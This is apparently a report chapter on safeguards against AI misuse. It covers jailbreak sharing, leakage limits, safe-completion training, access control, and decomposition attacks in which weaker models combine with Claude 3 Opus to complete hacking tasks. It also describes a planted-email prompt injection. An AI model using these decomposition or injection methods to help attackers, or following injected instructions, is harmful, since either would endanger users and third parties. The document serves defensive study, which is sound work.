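AI companies have begun to share some information about misuse. According to *FMF Information Sharing*, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed an agreement in March 2025 to exchange information about vulnerabilities (including jailbreaks and other ways around a model's safeguards), threats and worrying capabilities. The Forum's *Progress Update*, published about a year later, describes the arrangement as voluntary and says it covers chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and advanced cyber threats.

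This kind of exchange works better for jailbreaks than for fragments. One company can describe a jailbreak to another without revealing anything about its users, and the other can test its own models against it. A cover letter isn't worth reporting until a company knows that it's part of a fraud. Sharing therefore helps mainly after one company has identified an attacker, because it can give the other a reason to look again at requests that had seemed ordinary. OpenAI's tip, for example, led Anthropic to the political operation in Kenya.

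Companies have a stronger commercial reason to cooperate when they are the victims. FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026) reports that in April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced that they would share information through the Forum about Chinese-linked attempts to steal their technology. The same methods could help detect harmful requests spread across accounts, since copying a model can also involve many accounts that each look normal. But the plan concerns the companies' own property, and it does not commit them to compare requests that might serve a fraud or a weapon.

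Governments could extend threat sharing to more organisations. The US government's AI Action Plan recommends a centre, led by the Department of Homeland Security, for sharing information about AI security threats. *AI Integrity* (2026) objects that this centre would serve critical infrastructure, such as power and water, but leave out the companies that develop the most advanced models. It recommends a centre that would connect those companies with data-centre operators and national security agencies, so that each could learn from attacks on the others.

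In an issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) warns against confusing information sharing with incident reporting and incident response, because a mechanism meant to do everything may be too broad to act on or too narrow for oversight. Joining fragments from several companies would be a further, more intrusive task, because the companies would have to compare ordinary requests before anyone had grounds for suspicion. This would extend the privacy harms of a stateful defense to the customers of every participating company.

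## Which safeguards work without knowing the user's intent?

Providers couldn't recover a plan that nobody had typed, even if they compared all their users' requests, but they can use safeguards that don't depend on the user's purpose. They can limit how much their answers reveal about a dangerous subject, refuse to produce answers that a malicious user could use to cause harm, or reserve a capability for people they have vetted. These safeguards require other information, which can be just as hard to get.

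### Limiting what answers reveal

In their 2024 paper, Glukhov and colleagues propose a limit on leakage, the measure introduced earlier of how much an attacker learns about the answer to a harmful question. They call this limit information censorship. A mechanism M stands between the model and the user and can change or withhold any answer. M provides the guarantee if

> average leakage ≤ ε, for every possible set of k requests and every attacker considered.

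The provider chooses the limit ε and the number of requests k. An "attacker" here is a set of starting beliefs about the harmful question, so the provider has to decide how much attackers might already know. But it doesn't have to work out which users are attackers, because the limit covers every request.

The idea comes from privacy research. Data holders once tried to protect people by removing names from their records, but the remaining details, combined, could still identify someone. The mosaic attack similarly combines answers that seem safe one at a time. Differential privacy, a later way to protect personal data, adds random noise so that published results reveal only a limited amount about any one person.

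If a provider can't link contexts, M has to treat each answer without knowing about the others. The paper's composition theorem is meant to show how much several such answers can leak together:

> leakage from k answers ≤ kε + D₂ + D₃ + … + Dₖ.

Here ε is the most that one answer may leak, and Dⱼ measures how strongly answer j depends on the earlier answers, given the true answer to the harmful question. Without this dependence, every Dⱼ is zero, and twenty answers that each leak at most 0.005 leak at most 0.1 in total.

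The dependence terms account for answers that leak information only in combination. Suppose an attacker wants a four-digit PIN. One answer gives a random four-digit number, and another gives the sum of the PIN and that number, keeping only the last four digits. Neither answer leaks anything alone, so ε is zero. Together they reveal the PIN, and the leakage is log(10,000), or about 9.2, all of which comes from D₂.

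Two replies together can leak far more than the sum of what each leaks alone, even when every answer follows from a single true fact. Glukhov and colleagues claim that the D terms disappear in this case, so that leakage simply adds up, but a process of elimination is a counterexample. Suppose an attacker gives the true, harmful answer a probability of 10% and two harmless alternatives 45% each. Two replies each rule out a different alternative. Either reply alone raises the probability of the harmful answer to about 18%, for a leakage of 0.11. Both together make the attacker certain, for a leakage of 2.30, which is more than ten times the sum of the two separate leakages.

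The usual measure of information adds up as the theorem requires, but it covers what someone learns about every possible answer. The leakage measure covers only harmful answers, and the last step of the proof does not account for this difference. A provider that divides a total leakage budget by the number of answers may therefore allow more leakage than it intended.

### Answering one question in 230

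To show what a mechanism with such a limit might look like, Glukhov and colleagues adapt randomised response, a technique for protecting people who answer sensitive survey questions. The mechanism returns the model's real answer with probability t and otherwise returns something uninformative, such as an empty reply. Write L for the worst-case leakage, the most that any single uncensored answer could leak on average. Then

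> t = ε / L,

or 1 if L is already below ε. The empty replies leak nothing, so the average leakage is at most t × L = ε.

Suppose a provider wants to limit an attacker to 0.1 nats over 20 independent requests, and assume that leakage adds up. (A nat is the unit of information when the logarithms are natural.) This allows 0.1 / 20 = 0.005 nats per request. If the worst case is 1.15 nats, the leakage when an attacker's confidence in the right answer rises from 25% to 90%, then

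> t = 0.005 / 1.15 ≈ 1/230.

The service would answer about one request in 230 and return nothing for the rest.

The limit applies to the average leak, so a single attack can still reveal a lot. An attacker who sends all 20 requests has about an 8% chance of receiving at least one real answer, which might leak the full 1.15 nats. When an answer could lead to many deaths, a small chance of complete success may worry a provider more than the average suggests.

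The provider also has to know how many requests one attacker can send. Someone with ten unlinked accounts could send 200 requests instead of 20, which would raise the total from 0.1 nats to 1. To restore the original limit, the provider could answer only one request in 2,300. A provider can therefore use information censorship without knowing the user's intent, but it has to link accounts or make them hard to obtain.

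### What a leakage limit costs honest users

An honest user would also get only one answer per 230 questions. If empty replies are worthless to them, their expected benefit is t times what the uncensored model would provide. Someone who asked 20 questions would have a 92% chance of getting no answers.

The mechanism is especially wasteful because it uses the same t for every request, so the service would withhold a cover letter as often as an answer about a dangerous chemical. A provider could set t separately for each request, or apply the mechanism only to certain subjects. It would then have to estimate how much each answer could contribute to a harmful project, which is difficult when the request contains only a fragment of the project.

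Less crude mechanisms would also have a cost. Glukhov and colleagues derive a limit on how much an honest user can learn from any single answer under such a guarantee:

> benefit ≤ ε + R + G.

R is how much the user would have left to learn if they already knew the answer to the harmful question. G is how much the reply would teach an attacker about harmless answers to that question. The limit uses whichever harmful question and attacker make R + G smallest.

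For example, a doctor wants to know which of eight equally likely antidotes to use. The answer contains log(8), or about 2.1 nats, of information. If knowing the poison identifies the antidote, R is zero, and the doctor can get little information under the guarantee unless G is large. If knowing the poison only narrows the choice to two antidotes, R is about 0.69. For someone who wants help with a cover letter, R is large and the limit hardly matters. The guarantee therefore mainly limits help for people whose legitimate questions overlap with dangerous ones, such as toxicologists and security researchers.

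### Why the worst case is hard to find

All these calculations depend on L, and the 1.15 nats used above is only an illustration. To find the worst case for even one answer, a provider would have to consider every possible prompt and every attacker it wants to guard against. For several answers, it would also have to consider every combination of prompts, and the number of combinations grows too quickly to check them all.

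The provider would also need a list of harmful questions and their harmful answers. This is manageable for a multiple-choice test, where researchers can measure a small model's confidence in each option before and after an attack. But nobody can measure a person's beliefs that way, and the list can't include dangerous projects that nobody has thought of.

Experiments give only a lower bound on how much an answer leaks, because a cleverer prompt may extract more. If the true worst case were 9.2 nats, as with the PIN, a provider that had assumed 1.15 would allow eight times as much average leakage as it intended. It could answer only about one request in 1,840 without exceeding its limit.

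A provider might avoid random refusals by removing dangerous knowledge from the model. Glukhov and colleagues suggest that unlearning, a kind of training meant to do this, could be a way to censor information. They tried one method on Llama 3.1 70B. Its score on WMDP, the hazardous-knowledge test described earlier, fell from 66% to 37.5%, where guessing would score 25%. Its score on a broad test of general knowledge also fell, from 82.4% to 76%. Its chemistry score on WMDP dropped by 10 percentage points, although the researchers had targeted only biology and computer security.

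Decomposition still worked about as well against this model as against the original, possibly because the attack asks for ordinary facts, which the training wasn't meant to remove. The researchers lacked the resources to tune the method, so a better version might have removed more dangerous knowledge or done less collateral damage. But unlearning sets no limit on leakage, and they argue that it would need one to provide the guarantee.

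### Judging the answer instead of the user

Random silence treats a useful overview the same as detailed instructions. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to distinguish between them, using a method called safe-completion training. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) explains that earlier training taught models either to comply fully or to refuse, depending on what the user seemed to want.

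"From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions" gives two prompts that ask for the same calculation, for a circuit that ignites fireworks from a distance. OpenAI's older model o3 answered the more technical version in full and refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious. An attacker could therefore get the answer by changing a few words. GPT-5 withheld the figures even from the technical version. It referred the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offered a circuit template with symbols in place of numbers.

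The training has two stages. The first uses examples of three kinds of response: direct answers to harmless requests, general guidance when the details could be dangerous, and refusals with an explanation and alternatives when the model can't safely help even in part.

In the second stage, the model writes answers and receives a reward for each one. A grading model gives each answer a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is

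> r = h × s.

An answer can help by doing what the user asked or by offering a good alternative. The invented scores below show how this might work for the fireworks request.

| Possible answer | Helpfulness h | Safety s | Reward r |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full calculation | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.19 |
| A general explanation without figures | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 |
| A refusal with useful alternatives | 0.4 | 1 | 0.40 |
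| A bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |

The model learns to prefer the general explanation, which is safe to give, because a bare refusal is also safe but receives little reward.

OpenAI describes the aim as maximising helpfulness while strictly following its safety policy, but the formula is less strict about borderline answers. If the grader gave it a safety score of 0.7, the full calculation would earn a reward of about 0.67, more than the perfectly safe explanation earns. An answer is certain to earn nothing only if its safety score is 0.

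The safety score depends on a written policy, which OpenAI changed for this method. The old policy on wrongdoing was based on whether the user was seeking instructions. The new one is based on whether the answer would provide "meaningful facilitation", which means making a harmful act materially easier. Step-by-step instructions and troubleshooting help can both do this. A broad overview of how thieves steal cars is acceptable because it describes commonly known methods.

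Intent still matters when the user reveals it. Under the policy, if someone says they want to blow up a building, the model should refuse even general information that it would give to others. A user who hides the plan should get the general information but nothing more detailed.

This compromise works well when extra detail adds more harm than benefit. The earlier condition for refusing a request compared P × H with (1 − P) × B, where P is the share of requests that are malicious, H the harm and B the benefit. Suppose P is one in 1,000, H is 1,000 and B is 1. A full answer then does about as much harm as good. If a general answer keeps 60% of the benefit and only 5% of the harm, its expected value is about 0.6 − 0.05 = 0.55, which is better than a full answer or a refusal. The compromise may not be possible for a cover letter, because the fraudster and the honest applicant both want the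 finished letter.

### How well safe completion works

Yuan and colleagues compared safe-completion training with the older safety training on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four answers to each. In a controlled experiment, they trained two versions of a small reasoning model that differed only in their safety training. The version trained on safe completions gave safer answers to dual-use requests, and the two were about equally safe on clearly harmless and clearly malicious ones. A comparison of o3 with GPT-5 showed a similar pattern, although those models differ in many other ways.

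The researchers also report that the new training made the remaining unsafe answers less severe and the model substantially more helpful. One would expect this if the model gives general information where it previously had to either give full instructions or refuse.

However, OpenAI averaged helpfulness only over answers the grader considered safe. If the older model gave a complete but dangerous answer, that answer was left out of its average, while its unhelpful refusals stayed in. This choice could explain part of the gain in helpfulness. OpenAI also wrote the policy, trained the models and ran the evaluation, although human reviewers checked answers alongside the automated graders.

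Other researchers have taken up the idea that a safeguard should judge the answer. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work that trains models to give safe, informative responses instead of bare refusals. Its own, more cautious method keeps the existing boundary between requests that a model answers and those it refuses, and is meant to make the refusals more constructive. The model would therefore still answer a malicious request that looks ordinary enough to be permitted.

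### Why acceptable answers can still add up

Safe-completion training rewards the model for one answer at a time, given the prompt. If an attacker requests a program in one context and a business email in another, each answer can earn a safety score of 1 even though both serve the same crime. The reward also encourages the model to make each answer as useful as possible.

Safe completion also wouldn't withhold the secure programs in Jones and colleagues' coding experiment. A better grader wouldn't help, because the programs have no flaw until the weak model adds one.

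General answers may even help an attacker who doesn't yet know how the parts of a plan fit together. An overview can explain the stages of a crime without making any of them much easier. The attacker could then ask about each stage in a separate context, using ordinary technical language. Each answer might stay below the threshold for meaningful facilitation while the overview and details together go well beyond it. A provider could lower the threshold, but honest users would then get less help with every subject that has a dangerous use.

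In the decomposition tests described earlier, an attacker who split up the hazardous biology questions scored lower with GPT-5's help than with o3's, which had the older refusal training. GPT-5's safe-completion training may have contributed to the difference, but the models differ in other ways and there were only 50 questions.

The results for agents were less encouraging, since GPT-5 completed most of the split tasks in DecompBench, the simulated workplace. Agents also take actions, so a policy about how much detail to provide may not suit them. An agent either copies a file or doesn't, and a "general" version of that command may be useless.

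### Deciding who may use a capability

A licensed fireworks technician needs the figures that GPT-5 withheld. Rewording the request cannot prove that the user has a licence, but a check outside the conversation might.

Glukhov and colleagues made an early proposal for this kind of control in their 2023 paper. They argue that companies should treat misuse partly as a problem of computer security, where engineers routinely contain people and programs they don't trust. Their system assigns an ordered security level to every user, model, tool and file. It then enforces fixed rules:

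- A tool carries out instructions only from a user or model at its own level or above.
- A user or model can read a file only if the file is at the reader's level or above.
- A user, model or tool can change a file only if the file is at its own level or below.
- A user or model can create new tools and files only at its own level or below.

Suppose a company's assistant can read and send email. A stranger's message might contain hidden instructions to forward the company's invoices. The system gives the message a low trust level, so the trusted assistant can't read it directly. A separate model with a low trust level can read the message, but the email tool doesn't accept commands from that model, so the instructions can't reach the tool whatever the stranger wrote.

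These rules also prevent the assistant from receiving useful information in the message, such as the time of a meeting. The researchers therefore add a filter based on approved templates. The low-level model might select a template for a meeting request, with blanks for the sender, date and subject. The trusted assistant receives the template, while the system stores the contents of the blanks separately. Because the number of templates is limited, the company can check them all in advance.

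This design protects tools and data from untrusted text, which is a different problem from a user collecting harmless answers. To control dangerous capabilities, a provider would need a rule about confidentiality:

> allow the request only if clearance(user) ≥ level(capability).

The paper says that its framework can easily be adapted for confidentiality, but the one rule it suggests runs in the same direction as the rule for protecting data from tampering. The classic military model it cites uses the opposite direction, so people can read material only at their own level or below. If the rule were corrected to match, a provider could reserve detailed help with hacking for users with a high clearance, without trying to infer their intent from a prompt.

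The rule works only if someone assigns the clearances correctly. Glukhov and colleagues assume that some users and sources are trustworthy and others aren't, and leave the system's designer to decide which is which.

### What identity checks and trusted access can establish

An identity check can establish that an account belongs to a particular person. This makes it harder to open many accounts and gives investigators someone to contact, though it doesn't show what the person wants. An affiliation check adds information about the user, such as whether they work for a hospital or a security company.

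For some work, even affiliation isn't enough. A security consultant may have permission to test one client's network but not another's. The provider would need evidence that the particular job is authorised, such as confirmation from the client, and perhaps a technical restriction that keeps the agent on that client's systems.

Bayes' rule shows how much a check could help. Suppose one applicant in 10,000 is malicious, and the check accepts 90% of honest applicants but only 1% of malicious ones. The odds that an accepted user is malicious are

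> (1 / 9,999) × (0.01 / 0.90) ≈ 1 in 900,000.

The check has reduced the risk per user by a factor of 90, even if honest and malicious users then send identical requests. But people who want to misuse a powerful model have a strong reason to apply for access, so they may make up a much larger share of applicants than of ordinary users. The most capable attackers may also be the most likely to pass the check.

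Companies already restrict some models in this way. Anthropic reserved Mythos 5 for trusted partners, and in September 2026 OpenAI limited the full cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers. The terms "partners" and "testers" don't make clear how an outside security consultant could qualify, or whether the companies check each project as well as each person.

Restricting a capability to a small group reduces the number of people who can misuse it, even if the screening is poor. Showing that the screening works is much harder. If one in 10,000 people would misuse the capability, a randomly chosen group of 500 users would include only 0.05 misusers on average, so a year without an incident would be almost no evidence that the screening had kept anyone out. OpenAI's reported refusal rate for Astra isn't evidence that the screening works either, because it measures how the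 model responds to requests, not how the company chooses users.

### Exclusion, stolen accounts and downloadable models

Any check that relies on recognised institutions will exclude some people with good reasons for asking. The students in the study by Campbell and colleagues were defending computer networks, but they might not have an employer who could vouch for them. Independent researchers and staff at small organisations without the time to apply would have the same difficulty. If attackers had obtained equivalent capabilities elsewhere, they could then have better tools than many of the people trying to stop them.

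A provider could reduce this problem by offering several levels of access. A student might get help analysing malware but not writing a working exploit, and a university could vouch for a whole class. This would give more people access, but it would also give attackers more institutions to deceive. Someone would still have to decide which institutions to trust, and the provider may find it easiest to approve large customers it already knows.

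Criminals can also steal accounts that have been granted clearance. If they steal one in 1,000 approved accounts, the risk that a malicious user controls any given account is 900 times the one-in-900,000 figure above and ten times the original share of malicious applicants. Each stolen account would also have fewer restrictions than an ordinary one. Providers can require stronger logins and watch for sudden changes in how someone uses an account, but watching for changes brings back some of the monitoring that access control was meant to reduce the need for.

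The operators of the job fraud described earlier tried to recruit real people to lend their identities, and such people could pass an identity check with genuine documents. An impostor who got a job at an approved security company might also receive access through the employer. Checking the organisation wouldn't reveal the impostor, because the organisation would have been deceived too.

Access control has no effect on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computer. The developer can't withdraw copies or check who is using them. Restricting a company's own model therefore helps only while that model can do something important that downloadable ones can't. On the hazardous biology questions, for example, GPT-5 added nothing to what Qwen3-235B could do alone.

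Attackers can also combine a downloadable model with the unrestricted functions of a guarded one, as Jones and colleagues describe. If a company reserves only its most advanced hacking tools for approved users, everyone else can still ask for ordinary programming help. This is reasonable because millions of honest people need that help, but it does little to stop the attack.

### Testing models together

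Developers usually test whether someone can misuse their model by itself. Jones and colleagues propose also testing it in combination with other available models. In their formal description, an attacker has a set of models and can choose a different one for each step, using all earlier answers to decide what to ask next. The attack succeeds if any step produces the harmful result. Testing one model is the special case in which the set has one member.

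The researchers found a pattern similar to the one in the earlier coding experiment when they tested 130 invented hacking tasks. This time a weaker model chose the harmless tasks for Claude 3 to solve, as well as writing the final program. GPT-4 judged whether the program would work. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

| Model that writes the final program | Alone, one prompt | Alone, in steps | With Claude 3 Haiku | With Claude 3 Opus |
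|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 2.3 | 1.5 | 3.8 | 5.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 10.8 | 8.5 | 17.7 | 21.5 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 3.8 | 10.8 | — | 13.1 |

On its own, Claude 3 Opus completed less than 2% of the tasks because it refused nearly all of them. Combining it with Mixtral doubled Mixtral's success rate. A developer that tested Opus only by itself would have concluded that it gave attackers almost no help.

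The result for Haiku and Mixtral suggests that the partner doesn't have to be the strongest model. Each completed at most 10.8% of the tasks alone, but together they completed 17.7%. Chance could explain a difference this small, and the tasks were easier to judge automatically than a real intrusion would be. The result is still a reason to test a model with several partners, including generally weaker ones that refuse less often.

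The choice of partner can greatly change the result. A developer who ran the coding experiment only with Llama 2 13B as Opus's partner would have missed most of the danger that appeared with Llama 2 70B. A developer could also miss that danger if the larger model came out after the test. Jones and colleagues therefore want developers to keep evaluating a model for as long as it is in use.

Testing every combination would soon become impractical. Fifty models form 1,225 pairs, before counting groups of three or different ways of dividing the work. A developer could start with the most capable downloadable models and pair them with models that have special tools or rarely refuse. As with the search for worst-case leakage, finding no dangerous combination wouldn't prove that none exists.

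Jones and colleagues argue that developers should weigh the benefits of a capability against the harm it makes possible, even if the model itself never produces anything malicious. They give the example of a model whose only skill is explaining information clearly. It could help an attacker by summarising server records for a weaker model, but it could also help defenders notice an attack and repair the software. A dangerous combination therefore doesn't automatically mean that the developer should withdraw its model.
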